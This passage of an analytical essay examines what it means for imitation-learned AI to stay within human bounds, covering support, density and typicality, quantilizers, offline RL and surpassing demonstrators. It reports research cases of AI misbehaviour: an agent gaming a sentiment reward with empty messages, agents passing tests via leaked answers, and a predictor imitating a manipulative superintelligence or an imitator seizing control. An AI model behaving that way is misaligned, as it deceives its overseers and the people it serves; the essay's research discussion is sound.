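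It is also unclear which people set the bound. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that a model that predicts humans might produce something that no human in its training data could have produced, but nothing beyond what some conceivable human could produce. That limit is much looser than the one set by the recorded drivers, and I can't think of a test that would locate it.

A developer can use recorded data to check a narrower version, in which the system considers only actions that appear in the dataset when estimating values. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) call this the sample constraint in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It is very strict when actions are continuous, because two drivers almost never turn the wheel by exactly the same angle. They propose allowing any action within a small distance of a recorded one, with a smaller distance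 around good actions and a larger one around poor actions. They proved that with enough data these neighborhoods closely approximate the demonstrators' true support, provided no part of that support is very thinly covered.

### What rarity means

The choice between support and density arises in practice in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system for reward from fixed recordings. A density constraint keeps the divergence between the new policy and the demonstrators' policy below some limit. A support constraint allows any action whose probability among the demonstrators exceeds a threshold ε. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalizes only actions outside the allowed set, so the policy can choose the best action inside it.

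Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, put the two kinds of constraint on one scale. In the notation used for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), their best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s)^(λ/β) · exp( A(s,a)/β )

where μ is the demonstrators' policy, β is the temperature and λ sets the type of constraint. At λ = β this is AWR. At λ = 0 the first factor is 1 for every action that anyone took, so it no longer matters how common the action was. Values of λ above β favor common actions even more than AWR does.

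Suppose the three-lane junction also has a hard shoulder. One driver in 10,000 uses it, and it saves a minute, as the left lane does.

| Policy | Share using the hard shoulder | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 0.01% | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.02% | 2 |
| AWR, β = 1 | 0.024% | 2.4 |
| Support constraint, λ = 0, β = 1 | 40% | 4,000 |

All four policies stay within human support. Setting the threshold ε at 0.001 would rule out the hard shoulder and cap the ratio for any single action at 1/ε, or 1,000, so a support constraint with a threshold is also a very loose density limit.

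Mao and colleagues call the support constraint the least restrictive of the existing options. They make a good argument against density constraints, proving that a limit on the policy's divergence from the demonstrators also limits how far it can outperform them, even when the data contain optimal behavior. For example, if most of the recorded drivers are poor, a policy that has to resemble them will be poor too.

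The disagreement is about what a developer should infer from an action's rarity. In offline reinforcement learning, the main worry is that value estimates are unreliable for actions nobody tried. An action that a few people tried is acceptable if its estimate is sound. But drivers may avoid the hard shoulder for a reason that journey time leaves out, such as keeping it clear for ambulances. A support constraint ignores that reluctance, which is useful information unless the score already captures everything that matters. In that case, a density limit needlessly lowers performance.

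### The likeliest run of coin flips

Typicality is easy to confuse with high probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and someone flips it 100 times. The most likely run is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails, because each of the 40 tails divides the run's probability by 1.5.

Yet nobody should expect to see 100 heads in a row, because the probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Only one run is all heads, while about 10²⁸ runs have exactly 60 heads, with a combined probability of 8 percent. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives the chance of between 50 and 70 heads as about 97 percent.

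Information theory makes this precise with the typical set. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, define it as the runs in which

−(1/T) · log₂ p(run) is within ε of H

where T is the number of flips and H is the entropy, the average surprise per flip in bits. For this coin H is 0.97. The all-heads run has only 0.74 bits of surprise per flip, so it falls outside the typical set unless ε is large. As runs get longer, the typical set comes to contain nearly all the probability.

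A run can therefore be atypical by being too predictable. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls such text over-typical and unusually surprising text under-typical. It shows that almost all long grammatical strings are under-typical for any given language model, so typicality excludes most of what support allows. Over-typical text is a known problem in practice. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments in which the model's most probable output was usually an empty string. Their method picks words whose surprise is close to the model's average surprise at that point. It reduced repetition in summaries and stories, and its quality was competitive with standard methods.

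Average surprise is only a partial test, however. A sequence of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the right average and belongs to the typical set, but anyone who saw it would suspect the coin. A system can pass one test of typicality and fail another, so a claim that it behaves typically should specify the test.

### Selecting steps or selecting whole runs

Now suppose a developer wants heads and keeps only the top tenth of whole runs. Those runs have 66 heads or more, and about 69 on average. They are a little unusual, but people flipping this coin would see them regularly. If the developer instead filters each flip separately, keeping the best 60 percent of outcomes, every run has 100 heads, even though this filter keeps a much larger share.

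The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. If a developer keeps the top tenth of whole 20-step runs, no run becomes more than 10 times as common. If the system instead samples from the top tenth of human actions at each of the 20 steps, the ratios multiply, and the limit for a whole run is

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10²⁰

Eight billion people who each drove ten times a day would need more than 3 million years to complete that many drives. Perhaps no one would ever do the whole run, even though each action in it is one that a tenth of people might take.

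The ratio reaches 10²⁰ only if people's choices at different steps are independent. Suppose one driver in ten accelerates at any given amber light. If drivers decide independently at each light, the chance of accelerating at all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. If the same impatient tenth accelerate every time, the chance is 1 in 10, and a system that always accelerates has a ratio of only 10.

AWR also works step by step. At β = 1 it takes the left lane 2.36 times as often as drivers do, so over 20 independent junctions, a drive that takes the left lane every time becomes about 28 million times as common. Language models usually generate text step by step too. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely words that together make up, say, 90 percent of the probability, so no word becomes more than 1.11 times as common at each step. A 500-word text can still become up to about 10²³ times as common.

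Nucleus sampling can make passages without a single unlikely word 10²³ times as common as they are in unfiltered text, but these passages are harmless, and the filtered text is usually better. A large ratio means that the developer has lost a guarantee, but it doesn't show whether harmful behavior has become more common.

One remedy is to choose among whole policies, as Jeremy Gillen's post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* does. It starts from a distribution over policies, which could be a model of human policies. Gillen extends the quantilizer's limit to any method that multiplies each policy's probability by a weight and then rescales the probabilities. In this case, q is the average weight divided by the largest weight. Gillen also suggests setting q according to how reliable the score has been on ordinary behavior, so that the system optimizes less when the score is less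 reliable.

A commenter on the post objects that "policies made of individually likely actions may be unlikely in aggregate". A planner that has to build a long policy piece by piece can't easily sample from the top tenth of complete policies. If the pieces are independent, the developer can divide one allowance among them. To keep the ratio for a 20-step run at 10, the system could sample from the top 89 percent of actions at each step, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1. The commenter doubts that policies often divide into independent pieces. Gillen hopes that approximate divisions will be enough, but had not worked this out.

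### Clones that mix people together

Even when whole runs are filtered, the clone can combine actions in ways no human did, because it still chooses them one at a time. Suppose half of the kept drivers skipped the petrol station and took the main road, while the other half filled up and took a mountain road with nowhere to refuel. If the clone has no memory and its input leaves out the fuel gauge, it makes each choice independently with probability one half. On a quarter of its drives it skips the petrol station and takes the mountain road, which none of the drivers did. The density ratio for that combination is infinite, so the clone exceeds the limit of 10 and violates the support definition, even though it copies each individual choice perfectly.

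Plain cloning can make the same mistake without any filter. Giving the policy its own history as input helps, since a clone whose input shows that it skipped the petrol station can learn to stay on the main road. Language models already do this because they condition on the text so far. Carey states the quantilizer's guarantee for whole policies, so a developer who relies on it needs a clone that keeps each person's choices together.

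### Unfamiliar situations

A language model's memory of its own text can also work against the developer. Cohen and colleagues had an AI agent act as a teacher in written conversations with a student, played by the open language model Mixtral. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped its total KL divergence from how Mixtral itself would play the teacher at 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

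The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the scoring model rated as neutral, a reasonably good score. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent began sending empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so each one added almost no divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the unmodified teacher better than the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time.

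A filter that produced 10 nats of divergence would keep about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model of people. Making the conversations longer with the same total divergence allowance lowered the divergence per token, but silence was at least as frequent. Cohen and his co-authors advise developers to measure divergence over the whole episode, for much the same reason that a filter's strictness depends on its unit.

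The theory suggests that more human data would not solve this, because seeing more data doesn't make an idealized imitator's doubts about unprecedented events any harder to exploit. More data does leave fewer simple events that have never happened, but the proof shows that this happens extraordinarily slowly. The experiment is much weaker evidence than the theorem, since it involved only a few training runs and a harmless failure.

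They describe the usual approach as "don't do anything I wouldn't do" and propose replacing "wouldn't" with "mightn't". The system would stay close to the cautious imitator from the travel-agent example. If the true demonstrator is among the candidate models the imitator considers, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. In that case, a system that takes each action at most c times as often as the imitator also takes it at most c times as often as people do. But nobody has yet built a practical version of this imitator for large models.

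In Cohen and colleagues' earlier analysis of the cautious imitator, a person chooses the action whenever the imitator asks for help. The combined density ratio at each step is therefore at most 1 plus the probability of asking, so it never exceeds 2. These ratios multiply across steps, and even small excesses above 1 compound over a long run, which helps explain why the guarantee for whole runs is so loose. As an event becomes rarer among people, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls far more slowly.

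### Which safety claim needs which definition

| Safety claim | Definition it needs | What a developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The system never does anything wholly inhuman | Support, among people and over whole runs | Distance from each action or run to the nearest recorded one |
| Disasters that are rare among people stay rare | Bounded density ratio over whole runs | Rates of named events among people and under the system |
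| Laws, supervisors and institutions built for people will work on the system | Typicality | How often a judge can tell the system from people |

The first claim is hard to confirm from recordings. If an action never appears in 1,000 drives, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 drivers in 1,000 take it. The claim is also not very reassuring, because people have done terrible things.

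For the second, counting works when an event is fairly common. If people brake hard on 2 percent of drives and the system does so on 9 percent, the ratio is 4.5. Measuring rare events takes far more test drives. A list of events also can't include harms that nobody thought of, and the 1/q limit is supposed to cover those.

A developer can partly check for those by training one clone on all the drives and another on only the filtered ones. For each drive the second clone produces, the developer subtracts the first clone's log probability from the second's for each action and adds up the results. With q = 0.1 and two perfect clones that remember the whole drive, the total should not exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, if nothing on the road is random. A much larger total means that the second clone is recombining drives or making errors. The check can miss a fault that both clones share.

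Typicality supports the most ambitious argument for imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person, and they expect advanced imitators to imitate people better than that. One objection is that no data exist on what people would do with that much power, so an imitator that acquired it would be in an unfamiliar situation, where its resemblance to people is least certain.

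After filtering, the training target is no longer people in general, so Cohen and Hutter's argument needs a new premise about the people who passed the filter. If the filter selects calm and skillful drivers, the premise may be easier to accept. If it selects for winning elections or making money, the top thousandth may be much more willing to seize power than the average person. A developer can test whether a driving clone is typical of the filtered group by asking whether a judge can tell its drives from equally fast human ones. If the judge can't, the clone resembles the people who passed the filter, and the developer still has to find out what those people are like.

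## Can a system trained on people's best work exceed every person?

Filtering can't add a better action than the best one in the recordings. But nobody is at their best all the time, so a system that always performed at people's best level would do better on average than any person.

### Always on a good day

Suppose a golfer takes 3, 4 or 5 strokes on each of 18 holes, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The golfer's rounds average 72 strokes with a standard deviation of 3, and the best tenth of them average just under 67. A system that imitated those best rounds perfectly would match that average and beat a champion who averages 70. It would still do worse than the best tenth of the champion's rounds, which average about 65.

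Selecting single holes improves the score much more. A clone trained only on the holes that the golfer played in 3 strokes finishes every round in 54, a score the golfer would reach about once in 69 billion rounds. But the clone never plays a hole better than the golfer has already played it.

Luck reduces both gains. If half the variance comes from wind and lucky bounces, the first clone averages about 69.4 and the second 63. Both still beat the champion's average, though the first does so only narrowly.

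### Going with the majority

A system can also outperform its demonstrators without any filter if they make different mistakes. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five ways an imitator can beat people, the first of which is by being less noisy. People answer the same question differently, and a model that consistently gives the average answer avoids their individual errors.

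Zhang and colleagues proved that a plain imitator can't beat its best expert on average, but they also showed that changing how the system picks its actions can overcome this limit. A trained network normally samples from the probabilities it learned. Lowering its sampling temperature (a different setting from the β in AWR) makes it choose the most likely action more often. Near zero, it always takes that action, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

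Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a chess position, and the rest split evenly among twelve mistakes. An imitator that samples from the players' moves finds the best move 40 percent of the time, and one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. But if the other 60 percent all make the same mistake, the second imitator always makes it too.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on online chess games from players below a maximum rating. The networks saw the moves as text, without a board or the rules. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500 when the sampling temperature was close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, because weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them, which the researchers link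 to less varied data. A quality filter could therefore reduce the improvement if the people who pass it tend to make the same mistakes.

A rating of 1500 is ordinary for online chess, so these networks exceeded their demonstrators but not people in general. Imitation also fell well short of the best players in StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered the original AlphaStar in the game's official online matches in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. After training only on human games, it reached an average rating of 3,699, based on 30 games with each of the three races. This was above 84 percent of ranked players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, its ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, above 99.8 percent of players.

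Mathieu and colleagues later built a stronger clone. Lowering its sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised its win rate against the built-in opponent from 84 to 88 percent. After the clone was fine-tuned on the best games, the same change raised its win rate from 90 to 95 percent. They say their cloned players learn "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset".

### Who is being imitated?

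A model that averages thousands of players may not play like any one of them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, make the same point about language models, which learn to imitate many people rather than one. They describe three ways such a model can outperform everyone it imitates: it can cancel out individual errors, as in chess, answer each question as the right specialist would, or combine facts known to different people.

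The second way needs neither a filter nor a low sampling temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly and 30 percent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each gets 60 percent right. If each of them writes 90 percent of the text on their own subject, an imitator that samples from that text gets

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

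or 84 percent right on both subjects. The proof by Zhang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that each expert is equally likely to respond to any question. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often about everything, the imitator would get only 60 percent.

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by fine-tuning a small language model on invented facts about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each simulated expert knew as little as 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts was right more than 80 percent of the time when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers instead, it was right only about as often as a single expert. The experts' errors were independent by design, but real people often share misconceptions, as the paper points out, so a majority vote among them would help less.

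A model might learn who runs a company from one person and where that executive was born from another. By combining these facts, it could say where the head of the company was born, although neither person could. Selection alone can't produce an answer like this, which is better than the best recorded one.

Filtering single actions makes the clone a stranger mixture of the people it imitates. It may take bends like the fastest driver and wait at junctions like the most patient one. This combination could be better than either driver, or it could be dangerous if the fast driver's cornering was safe only because that driver braked early.

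### Bounded by which human?

A developer who calls such a system human-bounded could be comparing it with an individual, with the whole population or with an idealized person.

A system is bounded by one individual if it is no better overall than some real person. This would be the most useful guarantee, because a supervisor with that person's abilities could follow everything the system does. It fails in the lawyer and cryptographer example, even without selecting the best demonstrations.

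If the population sets the bound, somebody could have done each thing the system does, although no one person could have done all of them. A large enough team could then check its work, given time. But nothing limits how much of the population's skill the system can use at once, or how fast.

An idealized human has ordinary human skills but no lapses, like the golfer who plays every hole in 3. This bound gives the least assurance. Nobody has recorded such a person, so a developer has nothing to compare the system with. People's experience of how humans fail is also a poor guide to someone who doesn't. For example, auditors catch some embezzlers because the embezzlers get careless, and that experience may not help them catch one who never does.

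### Asking for a score that nobody reached

A developer who conditions a policy on a score can also try to get better behavior than was recorded, by entering a target score higher than any in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a target far above the data "an extrapolation request", because training doesn't determine how the policy will respond to it.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests on recordings of trained software agents controlling simulated robots. They used the simple network from the *RvS* experiments. When trained on poor data, the network scored higher as the target rose, until the target neared the best recorded score. Beyond that, the network's score dropped sharply.

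The Decision Transformer did not collapse in this way. It receives the target and the robot's situation as separate inputs, and the researchers suspected that targets outside its training data were not affecting its output. To test this, they merged the two inputs so that the target had to affect the output, and the model collapsed too.

Their fix has two parts. The first samples high-scoring runs more often during training. The second takes the top 5 percent of runs, raises their targets by a random amount to at least the best score in the data, and trains the policy to choose the same recorded actions. The policy learns to respond to targets this high by imitating the best runs.

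| Method | Average score over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Conditioning on an expert's score | 64.6 |
| With more sampling of high-scoring runs | 61.7 |
| With raised targets | 73.1 |
| With both parts of the repair | 76.5 |
| Filtered cloning of the top tenth | 74.0 |

An expert scores 100 on this scale. Most of the improvement came from raising the targets, and sampling good runs more frequently helped only when the targets were also raised. The repaired method beat filtered cloning by 2.5 points, almost entirely because of datasets that recorded an agent's training history. Conditioning can also do better than the figure of 64.6 suggests, because developers can tune the target by trying several values in the environment. Nguyen and colleagues object that such tuning defeats the purpose of learning from recordings alone.

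The repaired policy can still score much higher than any recorded run, as it did in the Atari games Q\*bert and Seaquest when Nguyen and colleagues asked for five times the best recorded score. But the recordings were poor, and on a scale where a professional player scores 100, the policy reached only 19.1 in Q\*bert and 1.4 in Seaquest.

Requesting a good result can also have no effect. Mathieu and colleagues trained a model to imitate human StarCraft II games, with each game's result as an input. Setting that input to a win did not change how the model played. The researchers attribute this to unpredictable opponents and to the method's inability to combine good parts of different games.

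### Asking for better work than any person's

Users can ask a language model for higher-quality output in ordinary words. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes asking GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that there was no single solution. A second title suggested a more capable author by presenting the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, and the model then at least appeared to attempt a solution.

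Asking a predictor for something becomes risky when no human author is likely to write it. The paper compares requests for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. In 1990, such a game most likely came from two brilliant people, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A model that predicts the text most likely to follow the 2022 request would therefore imitate a computer.

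The same thing can happen with any kind of work. Suppose AI systems write one in 1,000 documents on some subject, and people write the rest. Suppose also that one in 100 of the AI documents meets a certain standard, compared with one in a million of the human documents. AI systems would then have written about 91 percent of the documents that meet the standard. A quality filter set at that standard would keep mostly AI work, so a model trained on the filtered documents would no longer be imitating people's best work.

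The main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that a model could imitate a malicious superintelligence. The model only has to predict that such systems could exist and what they might write, which it could do without being superintelligent or having seen examples. If it assigns a lower probability to the requested result than to such a system already existing, the system becomes the more likely author. For example, the model might rate a full solution to alignment within a year as less likely than a fake one written to manipulate its readers.

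The paper considers removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any. But some would probably slip through, and a malicious AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. A simpler precaution is for the developer to make increasingly demanding requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, because asking for more would only add risk. The authors hope that careful requests could safely get work at the level of the best conceivable person or group, well above the median person. For anything beyond that, they expect the model to predict what an AI would write.

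This is mostly an argument from probability, with little experimental support. In the paper's main example, GPT-3.5 named "an AI writer" as the author of an article. The paper acknowledges that the model's extra training after pretraining may have taught it to describe itself as an AI.

### What comes along with success

Even when the best work is entirely human, a filter selects whatever helped produce it, most clearly risk-taking. As the swing-bridge example showed, a strict filter can favor gambles regardless of the drivers' personalities.

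Filtering by score can also raise the share of cheating if the score doesn't detect it. Suppose salespeople mislead the customer in 5 percent of calls, and those calls are twice as likely as honest ones to be in the top tenth by revenue. Misleading calls then make up about 10 percent of what the filter keeps. Most evidence of this comes from AI agents, some of which pass tests by using leaked answers. It shows that a success filter can keep cheating, but not how often successful people cheat.

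Ruthlessness is a trait of a person more than of an act, so what matters is how closely it correlates with success. Suppose ruthlessness and the score both follow bell curves, and call the 1 percent of people with the most of it ruthless. Their share among the people selected is then as follows.

| Correlation between ruthlessness and score | Everyone | Top tenth by score | Top thousandth by score |
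|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 3.1% | 8% |

A weak correlation has little effect under a mild filter but can have a considerable one under a strict filter. The table doesn't show the actual correlation, which probably varies by field. It could even be negative in work where people choose their partners and avoid those who have cheated them. A developer who trains a system to imitate successful negotiators or executives would have to measure it. The personality changes in language models trained on popular posts are weak evidence here, partly because the researchers didn't choose those posts for their authors' success.

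A developer can reduce the effect of luck by selecting people instead of single performances. This also selects more reliably for any trait that helps those people succeed. The developer then keeps everything they do, including behavior that never affected the score.

### Arguments about the human bound

Cohen and Hutter argue from typicality that imitation is safe, and their argument doesn't require the imitator to be worse than the best person at anything. An imitator that makes fewer mistakes than any golfer or lawyer could still have human aims, as long as selecting the best demonstrations hasn't changed its aims too.

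Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that imitation limits a system to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that the training task for language models is "harder than being an actual human". A scientist only has to run an experiment and write down the result, while a model predicting the report has to guess the result in advance. He concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained on this task ended up thinking as humans do.

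He is right about the difficulty of the task, but a harder task doesn't by itself produce a system that outperforms people in use. The model may fail at the hardest predictions. Even a perfect predictor, sampled without special instructions, would write what people write, including their mistakes. Its extra ability would affect the output only if someone drew it out, for example by selecting among its answers, asking for better ones or training it further.

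Steven Byrnes argues for a different kind of limit in his 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. People keep learning for years, and he thinks a system can't acquire this ability by imitation. A clone of an excellent driver can copy what the driver does now, but copying doesn't give it whatever process would make the driver better next year. If Byrnes is right, a pure imitator could outperform everyone at first and still fall behind people who keep improving.

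A commenter replies that Byrnes defines continual learning too narrowly, since a system that stored the equivalent of 1,000 unwritten textbooks in a database would have learned something, whatever method it used. Another commenter points to February 2026 work by the AI company Sakana on instantly updating a language model from a document. Both describe systems that add to what they learned by imitation. Once a clone of the best drivers also learns from its own drives, the recordings no longer limit how well it can drive, and the developer can no longer rely on it having learned only from people.
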